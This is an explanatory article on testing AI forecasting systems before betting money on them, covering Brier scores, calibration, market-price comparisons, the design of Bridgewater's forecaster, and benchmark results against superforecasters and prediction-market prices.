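# Can AI forecasts justify large financial bets? How to test and verify a model's conclusions before committing money

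## What a forecast must show before money follows it

An AI forecaster is a language model that takes a question about a future event and outputs a probability, usually with the help of a search tool and a fixed research procedure. For example, a user might ask whether a merger will close by June, and the system reads dozens of web pages and returns 64%. Such systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on many short-run questions, and some people bet money on their forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays one founder's account of a system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events. Businesses can use the same systems for much larger decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor or fund a drug trial.

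### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% is not wrong if the day stays dry. Only a run of forecasts can show whether the numbers mean anything, and somebody has to choose a way of scoring the run. The usual choice comes from a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the gap between each probability and the outcome, squared it, and averaged over all forecasts. In today's yes/no version, with p for the probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not):

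Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose a model gives 80% to a merger, which closes, and 30% to a strike, which also happens. The first forecast costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.265. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25, so this model did slightly worse than a shrug. (Brier's original formula adds up both outcomes, rain and no rain, and gives figures twice as large.)

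Exaggerating a forecast does not improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second comes from the randomness of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob 100%. Both would get the same count of right and wrong answers because they favour the same outcome, but Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

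Because the luck term depends on the questions, a raw Brier score means little by itself. Market prices scored 0.215 on the 144 scorable questions in *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) and 0.096 on a set of market questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system. The traders in the first set were not necessarily less skilled, because *ForecastGym* excluded every market priced below 10% or above 90%, which removes the easy questions. A fair test compares a model with a simple forecast on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) put 3,000 settled questions to six models without search tools. On the later questions, four of Anthropic's 2025 Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast, equal to the share of those questions that ended in "yes", scored 0.216, so the models' advantage over it was less than half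 their advantage over the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%.

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier published a check of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained on only half the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more. A user of those forecasts could correct for that error. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Where it rains three days in ten, someone who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A bettor therefore needs resolution as well as calibration. Statisticians assess resolution separately, as the degree to which forecasts distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

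### The price as a rival forecast

On Kalshi and its larger offshore rival Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 62 cents implies a 62% probability, because a buyer who believes that figure expects to break even. The price is therefore a forecast that other people have already made with their own money at risk, and a bet has a positive expected return only if that forecast is wrong in the direction the bettor thinks. The edge is the amount by which the true probability differs from the price in the bettor's favour.

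Comparing a forecast with the market price is a stricter test than the Brier score alone. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the price's score on the same questions, so a system that merely copies the price gets zero. In *AIA Forecaster*, the best earlier AI system had the market price in its prompt but scored 0.109 on the market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price. The newer system, which also had the price, scored 0.075, so it did improve on the price on those questions.

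Market prices also contain errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades and found that political prices were persistently too close to 50%. For example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before its outcome corresponded to a probability of about 83%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that prices of sports contracts on Kalshi matched outcome frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but drifted markedly near its end. Someone with a good model might profit from such biases, but they are hard to measure reliably. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculates that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero. Grouping related contracts by event and giving each event equal weight changed the loss to a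 gain of 4.1 cents.

### A contract at 40 cents

Take a contract that costs 40 cents while the model's forecast is 50%. If the forecast is right, the contract pays $1 half the time and is worth 50 cents on average. The expected gain is 10 cents, or 25% of the stake, before fees. Everything depends on the "if":

| True probability | Model's error | Expected gain per contract | Return on the stake |
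|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 10 cents | 25% |
| 45% | 5 points too high | 5 cents | 12.5% |
| 40% | 10 points too high | nothing | 0% |
| 35% | 15 points too high | −5 cents | −12.5% |

A ten-point error is not large, and it barely affects a track record. By the formula above, it adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If the true chance is 40%, a forecaster who says 40% can expect a score of 0.24, and one who is off by ten points can expect 0.25. A system can have an excellent average score and still make errors large enough to eliminate the whole gain on the bets its user picks.

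A difference this small makes a real edge hard to prove. If the model is right about the 40-cent contract, its advantage over the price is also 0.01. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, if forecast and price typically differ by 15 points, it takes about 350 settled forecasts to reliably detect an advantage of 0.02 and about 1,400 to detect one of 0.01. Few buyers of an AI forecasting service will see a record that long on the kind of question they care about.

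A more accurate forecast can also be less profitable, because a bet makes money on average only if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of an event with a true chance of 60%, a price of 50 cents and a forecast of 90%. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but someone who trusts it buys the contract and gains on average. Suppose a second forecaster says 45%. That forecast is closer to the truth than 90% and has a better expected Brier score, but someone who trusts it bets against the event and loses on average.

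### Three questions that people run together

"Can we trust the model?" covers three different questions: whether the system is accurate on average, whether this particular conclusion is sound, and how much money to bet on it.

A track record shows average accuracy, which can hide differences between topics. Opus 4.6, one of the Claude models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 0.192 overall, but 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics. There were only 34 geopolitical questions, and some topics are easier than others. Still, a company that wants a forecast about sanctions would be wrong to rely on the overall score. Even on a topic where the system does well, a particular forecast may rest on a page the model misread.

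A reader can partly check whether an individual conclusion is sound before the event. Astral Codex Ten describes a question put to FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, about the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The system produced a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes for $8. A competitor's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, but the 7% came with claims that anyone can check now: that more than 150 types of rhinovirus exist, that fifty years of vaccine work have failed, and that a budget under $500 million is probably far too small. If a claim that the forecast depends on is false, the forecast needs another look, however well the system scores on average.

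The size of the stake is a separate question from the quality of the forecast. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and varied only the rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk. Those rules materially changed the results, though the sample was small and preliminary. Gu and colleagues point to a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, including several whose forecasts beat the market's. Even if a 50% forecast is sound, someone who buys a contract for 40 cents that pays $1 if it wins will lose the whole stake half the time.

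### Many small bets and one large one

The harm from that last fact depends on whether the bettor can spread the money. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused one toss but offered to take a hundred. Samuelson thought this was a fallacy. A hundred tosses could lose the player $10,000 rather than $100, and repeating a bet one should refuse does not make it safe.

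Dividing a fixed sum among many bets is different from adding more bets. If the true chance of the 40-cent contract paying out is 50%, a bettor who puts $100 on it will lose the whole $100 half the time. If the bettor instead puts $1 on each of a hundred unrelated contracts with the same price and true chance, the chance of an overall loss falls to about 2%. This protects only against bad luck. If the model's estimate is 10 points too high on every contract, the expected gain is zero however the money is divided. Small bets also help reveal this error. After a few hundred results, the bettor will see that about 40% of the bets have won instead of 50%, and can stop with most of the capital intact.

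Suppose a drug programme costs $40 million and will be worth $100 million if regulators approve the drug, and the model forecasts a 50% chance of approval. The expected gain is $10 million and, as with the 40-cent contract, it disappears if the forecast is 10 points too high. But here the bettor doesn't have ninety-nine other programmes to offset the loss if this one fails. Drug programmes, acquisitions and factories can all be one-off bets, which are commitments too large to repeat often enough for averages to protect the bettor.

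Feedback fails here too. According to an article in the management magazine strategy+business, people can improve routine decisions by acting, seeing the result and adjusting, but a manager may face a strategic decision only once in a career. The result of the drug programme arrives years after the money has gone. Even then it is very weak evidence about the forecast, because approval is only 1.25 times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 40%. There is usually no rival forecast to consult either. An acquisition has an asking price, but no traders quote the probability that it will work. *AIA Forecaster* warns that access to market prices can hide differences in forecasting ability that matter in fields without them.

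That leaves the process to verify, meaning the sources, the calculations, the comparisons and the alternatives that the analysis dropped. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, writing about important business decisions, advise executives to review how a team reached its recommendation as well as what it recommends. They warn of teams that dismiss evidence against a favourite idea or rely too heavily on one piece of data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* gives the example of a new plant, where overconfident planners may underestimate the technical difficulties. Both sources are about human teams. A language model can plausibly make the same mistakes, but it can also make others, such as citing a source that does not support the claim, so a checklist for committees is only a start.

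### Where people disagree

It can be hard to tell whether a system's good record applies to a new question. Astral Codex Ten considers it foolish to doubt the systems on the kinds of question they have faced many times, such as who will win the next election, but is much less sure about long-range or strange ones. The writer asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, a goal into which the writer's own movement was pouring money. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. The writer decided that the question was outside the systems' range and carried on, while admitting that this looked bad. That decision may have been right, but anyone with a project to defend would want to make the same one.

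Others, including Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, are stricter and count a forecasting record only if it beats the market price. For small, repeated bets at quoted prices, this is hard to fault as a test of forecasting skill, provided the record is long enough and the bettor accounts separately for trading costs.

The most demanding position is that each conclusion needs its own verification, whatever the model's track record. The objections are that careful review can take days when the forecast took five minutes, and that a reviewer with worse judgment than the model may overrule it when it is right. These objections easily justify skipping review on a $20 contract, but they look weak for the $40 million programme, because review costs little compared with the stake and nothing else can catch a 10-point error before the money is spent.

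## How an AI forecasting system arrives at a probability

Bridgewater, a US hedge fund, built one of the best-documented AI forecasting systems. Several agents research the question independently, a supervisor tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the result. *AIA Forecaster*, the paper on the system, scores most of these steps separately, so a reader can see which ones improve a forecast and where a 10-point error might come from.

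### Ten agents, ten answers

The system starts with a yes/no question and a deadline, such as whether an index of US corporate bonds will be higher in a month. It gives the question to ten agents, which are copies of a language model (mostly OpenAI's o3, from 2025) with a search tool. Without seeing the others' work, each agent searches the news, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and eventually writes down its reasoning and a probability.

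Search matters because a model's own knowledge ends with its training data. In August 2025 Bridgewater ran the system on open prediction markets. On the 64 that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, and the latter is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. On 498 older questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes its questions from forecasting platforms and public datasets, search improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.114. Part of that gain came from follow-up searches, since agents that used the same search provider but had to write three queries in advance scored 0.117.

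Different runs on the same question can disagree widely. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs of another system on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump ordered the change. One run ended at 28% because it factored in that the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to redraw. The other four did not factor this in and averaged about 64%. The site did not make the change in time. Someone who ran the system once, with the contract at 50 cents, would probably have bought it and lost money.

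The simplest remedy for disagreement between runs is to average their forecasts. Suppose two runs give 30% and 70%. Whatever happens, one has a squared error of 0.49 and the other 0.09, for an average of 0.29. Their mean forecast, 50%, has a squared error of 0.25. The mean forecast's squared error is never higher than the runs' average, and the improvement is larger when the runs are further apart. In Bridgewater's tests, most of the improvement came from the first five runs, and using the median or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts made almost no difference. But averaging doesn't correct an error that most runs share. In the WorldAtlas case, the mean was 57%, still on the wrong side of 50%, because most of the runs had missed the same fact.

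### Why a supervisor has to do research

It seems natural to have another model read all ten answers and judge which arguments are best. Bridgewater tried several versions on the 498 questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| A model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model merges the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor that runs its own searches | 0.1125 |

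Using a model to merge the forecasts worked less well than combining them with simple arithmetic. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Any reader could plausibly make the same mistake, since the outlying forecast often has the most striking argument. But ignoring outliers would not be safe either, because the outlier in the WorldAtlas case was right.

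The supervisor in the finished system has a narrower job. It lists the points where the agents disagree and searches for facts that could settle them, for example by checking a claim that only one agent made. It then proposes a new forecast and labels its confidence high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if the supervisor's confidence is high. Otherwise, it keeps the plain average.

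The gain over averaging is small, and later work has not clearly confirmed it. Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests and found it worse than the mean. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a follow-up by Bridgewater and MIT, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to reconcile groups of related forecasts. When it saw only the numbers and the logical rules connecting them, the Brier score got 4% worse. With a different prompt that included the reasoning behind each forecast, the score improved by 6%. A small model the team trained for this task improved it by 9.3%, and a plain average of ten runs improved it by 6.6%, but the difference between these two results could be chance.

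The trained model had a clearer advantage in removing contradictions. Forecasting systems usually answer each question separately, so they can give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. Yuan and colleagues also asked about each event and its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but for single runs the typical gap (the root mean square, which a few large failures can dominate) was about 22 points. Averaging ten runs reduced the gap to 11 points, and the trained model reduced it to 7. A buyer can run this test before the outcome is known by asking for the chance that a merger closes and, in a fresh session, the chance that it doesn't. If the answers are 60% and 55%, at least one of them is wrong. Answers that add up to 100% may still be wrong.

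### The final push outward

Bridgewater's researchers found that language models hedge by keeping their forecasts too close to 50%. One agent had to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It calculated from the record's 14-year life that the chance of losing it in any given week was about 0.13%, but then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The researchers suspect that this hedging comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Changing the prompt did little to fix it, so they corrected the forecasts with a formula.

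The formula is a form of Platt scaling, a standard way to correct a model's probabilities after the fact. With p for the original forecast:

corrected forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a = √3 ≈ 1.73

The adjustment raises the odds to the power √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60%, for example, means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 2.02 to 1, or 67%. Similarly, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 33%, while 50% does not change. Bridgewater took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work and did not fit it to its own test questions. Fitting it to those questions would have made the adjustment look more effective than it was.

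This one-line correction improved the plain average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain several times the supervisor's. The complete system's published score is also 0.1076, so the figures don't show how much the supervisor adds once the correction is in place.

The correction, which raises a 60% forecast to 67%, uses no information about the question. It improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. It can also reverse a bet. If a contract costs 64 cents, a 60% forecast is a reason to bet against the event and a 67% forecast is a reason to bet on it, even though both are based on the same research.

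It is unclear whether models still need this push. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of competing bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions. Murphy found no clear gain with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yuan and colleagues applied Bridgewater's exact formula with GPT-5.1, and the score got 1.7% worse. Newer models may hedge less, but the studies also differed in their questions and in the rest of their systems. Someone about to bet on a forecast should therefore ask whether the supplier has adjusted it and tested the adjustment on the current model.

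### Other designs

Cassi, an AI forecasting company, had the top system on ForecastBench in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. The process resembles Bridgewater's, except that Cassi's system seems to run the search before the models start working separately. If the models all use the same documents, they all lack any fact that the search misses. In the first half of 2026, Cassi mainly improved how the system gathers and organises information.

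After each step of its search, the model in Murphy's system updates a running record of its probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping this record improved the Brier score on market questions from about 0.045 to 0.025 and reduced the typical spread between runs from 9 points to 3. The scores are so low partly because the system could see the market price. The record brought no clear gain with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

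In all these systems, a model reads the evidence and then writes down a number. Two designs from September 2026 try to show how the evidence leads to that number. In *LEAP* (2026), the model interprets each piece of evidence, and an explicit calculation combines the interpretations into a forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) produces a report that lets a reader trace the probability back to the evidence. This could help before a large bet, because a reviewer who disputes one piece of evidence could see how much the forecast depends on it.

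Calculating a probability with a formula may be less accurate than having the model write it. Murphy tested both methods on the same evidence for 80 questions. When the model wrote the probability itself, the Brier score was 0.088. When a formula combined the model's ratings of the evidence, the best version scored 0.117, even though Murphy had tuned it on those same questions. However, Murphy tried only one way of building such a formula, and the ratings came from a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash.

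### What the user sees

Some philanthropists wanted to end respiratory infections, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had to turn that goal into a precise question. He asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Two minutes later, the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After another three minutes, it put the probability at 7%.

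The explanation listed several conditions that must all be met. Products have to work against more than 200 viruses. The project's own plan is to bring them to market in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. People have to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, or pay to refit buildings with air cleaning. Finally, someone has to measure the result, but the United States doesn't routinely track colds across the population.

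The system did not give separate probabilities for these requirements, though the total depends heavily on them. Four independent requirements with a 50% chance each would all be met about 6% of the time. At 60% each, the figure is about 13%, and at 40% it is below 3%. A reader who wants to check the 7% would have to ask for the separate estimates.

The measurement requirement also changes the question. A donor wants to know whether people will have fewer colds, but the forecast partly reflects whether anyone could prove it. If lack of data lowered the forecast, 7% is too low an estimate of what the donor cares about. Alexander points out that the wording was ambiguous in a second way. If everyone went from four colds a year to two, the number of colds would halve, but the number of people who catch one would stay the same. A company that asks whether an acquisition will "succeed" leaves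 even more to the system's interpretation.

Bot makers in Metaculus tournaments report that some systems misread an open question as already settled and submitted a near-certain answer. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Some makers limit how close to 0% or 100% a forecast can go, so that such mistakes do less damage.

### Base rates and recent trends

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past, and a forecast can go wrong if "similar" is defined too broadly. In the WorldAtlas run that ended at 28%, the first search suggested that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time, and the forecast fell to 5%. Then the model found the president's order and the change on Google Maps, and the forecast rose to 65%. The 1% figure may have been correct for renaming attempts in general, but most of those presumably had no government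 order behind them. Among prize-winning bot makers in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half. The survey was small, and the better makers may have put more work into every part of their bots.

Models can also give too much weight to the latest data. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, used 1,283 contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the previous 12 weeks of returns without company names and asked it to rank the stocks the same way. The latest week had more than ten times the weight of the week before in GPT-4o's rankings, compared with about three times in the human players' rankings. Stocks that had just done well tended to do slightly worse afterwards,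 so on average the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher did worse than those it ranked lower.

The researchers then created artificial market returns to test whether the model was responding to a real pattern. Even when a good month was usually followed by a bad one, GPT-4o expected the latest movement to continue. A general instruction to avoid human biases had little effect. Telling the model that investors tend to extrapolate and that trends may reverse reduced the weight it gave the latest month by about a third, but did not remove the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar patterns in forecasts for the whole market.

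Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a range of outcomes. For about 500 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month, they gave it up to ten years of monthly returns and asked for an expected return, a low figure that the actual return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen within that range 80% of the time, but it did so only 69% of the time. The expected returns were also too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month when the returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%.

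Bridgewater's correction would not help here because it makes yes/no forecasts more confident, while these ranges needed to be wider. A company that asks a model what an acquisition will be worth, and not just whether it will close, can therefore get an overconfident answer, whereas Platt scaling corrects underconfidence. GPT-4o is an old model and had no search tool or forecasting system around it, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems. The comparison is easy to repeat with any model when past data exist. In this test, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns contained the actual result 78% of the time.

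## Accuracy against expert forecasters and against the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus regularly compare AI forecasting systems with skilled people. The institute runs ForecastBench, and Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. By the summer of 2026, neither could find a statistically significant difference between the best systems and the humans. But a bettor has to beat the market price rather than a panel of experts, and there is much less evidence that AI systems can do that.

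### Two contests with human experts

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions follow templates built on data series such as share prices, while its market questions more often concern one-off events with less data to look up. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions.

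The institute's claim of parity comes from a significance test. The test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability, called the p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually treat a gap as real only when the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is. That doesn't prove the systems are as good as the superforecasters. A p-value of 0.14 would be unsurprising if Google DeepMind's system were slightly worse and the benchmark had too few questions to show it.

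Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability ratio, which is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. That is equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome 70% and the bots giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead was 20.03 points, which corresponds to 70% against about 57%.

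The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least this much. Here too, the result does not prove the teams are equal. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the professionals could still have a real lead equivalent to 70% against 66%. They also did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

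Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament on the same platform. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. The 2026 article attributes the change of mind partly to the amount of research the systems can do. For one question, an agent from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, but still describes these placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

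### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a July 2026 reply to the institute, objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, and a randomised trial found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. However, the institute accepts the main point. It cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions settle, and that the overlapping margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead.

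In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) worked out from ForecastBench's code how the extrapolation treats market questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made a single round of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since settled. The AI systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench compares each group or system with the market price on the questions it answered. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830, which was 0.0173 better than the price's 0.1003. Cassi's system ranks higher because it beat the price by 0.0220 on its own questions.

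The comparison is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the price when the price is near 50%, but adjusting for this changed the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Prices in general may also have become harder to beat since 2024, and the adjustment does not account for that. If they have, the leaderboard understates the AI systems' skill relative to the 2024 superforecasters.

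Metaculus avoids much of the problem because its professionals answer new questions each season. In the spring they could also see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The professionals led the bots by 1.25 points in the spring and 0.26 in the summer, and neither lead was statistically significant. Good Judgment's statement in July that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin" was no longer true. The old baseline is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI systems look as good as experts on short-run questions.

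Good Judgment's objection to ForecastBench's questions is harder to answer. The benchmark's "market questions" include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record, and a system can look up a lot of relevant data for both. Good Judgment argues that clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations where data is sparse. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also quotes a reservation from a survey published in February 2026, that new AI systems enter the benchmark every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

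The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Why a tie with the experts is not enough

If an AI system and a panel of superforecasters were equally accurate, and both were slightly less accurate than the market price, the system would be a cheap substitute for the panel for a company that needs forecasts on questions no market covers. But on questions a market does cover, a bettor who trusted the system over the price would, on average, be relying on a worse forecast.

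Bridgewater's system statistically tied with superforecasters on 498 ForecastBench questions, with a Brier score of 0.1076 against their 0.1110 (lower is better). The researchers then built a harder test from a public prediction market, using markets on politics, economics, finance and technology that had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. *AIA Forecaster* reports that the system scored 0.1258 on these questions, worse than the market price at 0.1106 but better than OpenAI's o3 by itself at 0.1324.

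That gap of 0.015 is larger than the 0.01 advantage that a correct forecast had in the 40-cent example. In the August 2025 live test, the system did slightly better than the price, which scored 0.111, but only 64 markets had settled, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even a forecast that is less accurate than the price can contain information that the price lacks. The researchers looked for the weighted average of the two that gave the best Brier score on the harder test:

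combined forecast = 0.67 × market price + 0.33 × system's forecast

The combination scored 0.106, better than the price or the system alone. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the system very probably added information to the price. But the evidence is weaker than 1,610 independent questions would provide, because the questions come from 322 markets, each sampled at five dates.

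These weights reduce the expected gain in the earlier example, where a contract costs 40 cents and the system's forecast is 50%. Someone who believed the system outright would expect to gain 10 cents per contract, or 25% of the stake. With the weights, the combined forecast is about 43% and the expected gain is 3.3 cents, or 8%. At the ends of the interval for the weight, the gain would be 1.2 or 4.7 cents. Fees and the difference between buying and selling prices could use up much of the gain.

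A bettor also can't just copy the weights. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the best combination of the system's forecast and the market price gave 87% of the weight to the system, which had already been given the price, and still did slightly worse than the system alone. How much to trust a system over the price depends on the market, and a bettor can estimate it only from past forecasts in similar markets.

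### ForecastBench entries against the price

Dominus made the same comparison with the market price for every ForecastBench entry that had at least 50 settled market questions as of 11 August 2026. The 527 entries included the superforecasters' median. For each entry, the analysis subtracted the price's squared error from the entry's on every question and averaged the differences. It then redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the average depended on which questions the entry was scored on.

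In this test, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better.

The correction is necessary because when many entries are tested, some will beat the price by luck. An entry with no real advantage has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the price in a standard test. If all 527 entries were exactly as good as the price, about 13 would pass by luck. Most were clearly worse, so they had little chance of passing. Dominus counts 90 entries whose true advantage could be zero. About two of those would be expected to pass by luck alone, and Cassi's system and the superforecaster median were the only two that did pass.

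Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of all reported discoveries. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to 5% × rank ÷ number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and accepts that result and every result ranked before it. With 527 tests, Cassi ranked first with a p-value of 0.004, about 40 times its limit of about 0.0001. The superforecasters ranked second with a p-value of 0.017, against a limit of about 0.0002.

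The limits become looser further down the ranking because many strong results are unlikely to all be luck. If about 42 entries had p-values as low as Cassi's, all of them would have passed. The method is therefore poor at confirming winners when there are only a few. In this analysis it could not have confirmed fewer than six winners, because 2,000 random draws cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005. This minimum didn't affect the outcome, since even Cassi's p-value was well above it.

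Two entries can arguably be read separately because other people had already named them. The institute singled out Cassi in its July post, and Good Judgment defended the superforecasters in its reply. Testing one named candidate isn't a search through 527, so the ordinary p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 could apply.

This argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. ForecastBench included the superforecasters from the start as the human standard, before anyone knew how they would score. The institute named Cassi because it had come top on market questions, and the August analysis reused most of the same results, so Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is too low. A clean test would use only the questions Cassi answered after the July post.

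The test compared the 442 entries with a newer price than the one they were shown, although the article describes them as worse than the price they were shown. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Dominus also compared the 273 entries on the published leaderboard directly with each price, without a significance test, and found that 239 were no better than the newer price and 204 were no better than the older one.

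The entrants started with old information, which matters when judging their forecasting skill, although those with a search tool could update it. For a bettor, the newer price is the right comparison because nobody can buy a contract at last week's price.

### Forecasts that repeat the price

A system that sees the price can score well by staying close to it. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus found that, of 531 sets of forecasts, nine had a correlation above 0.99 and 77 had one above 0.95. A close match does not prove copying, because two good forecasts of the same event will often agree. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was about right.

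ForecastBench's baseline models show the effect of the market price more clearly, because the institute runs them on the same questions with and without it. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 points and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but the models would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Nearly all of their apparent skill on market questions came from the price in the prompt, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse.

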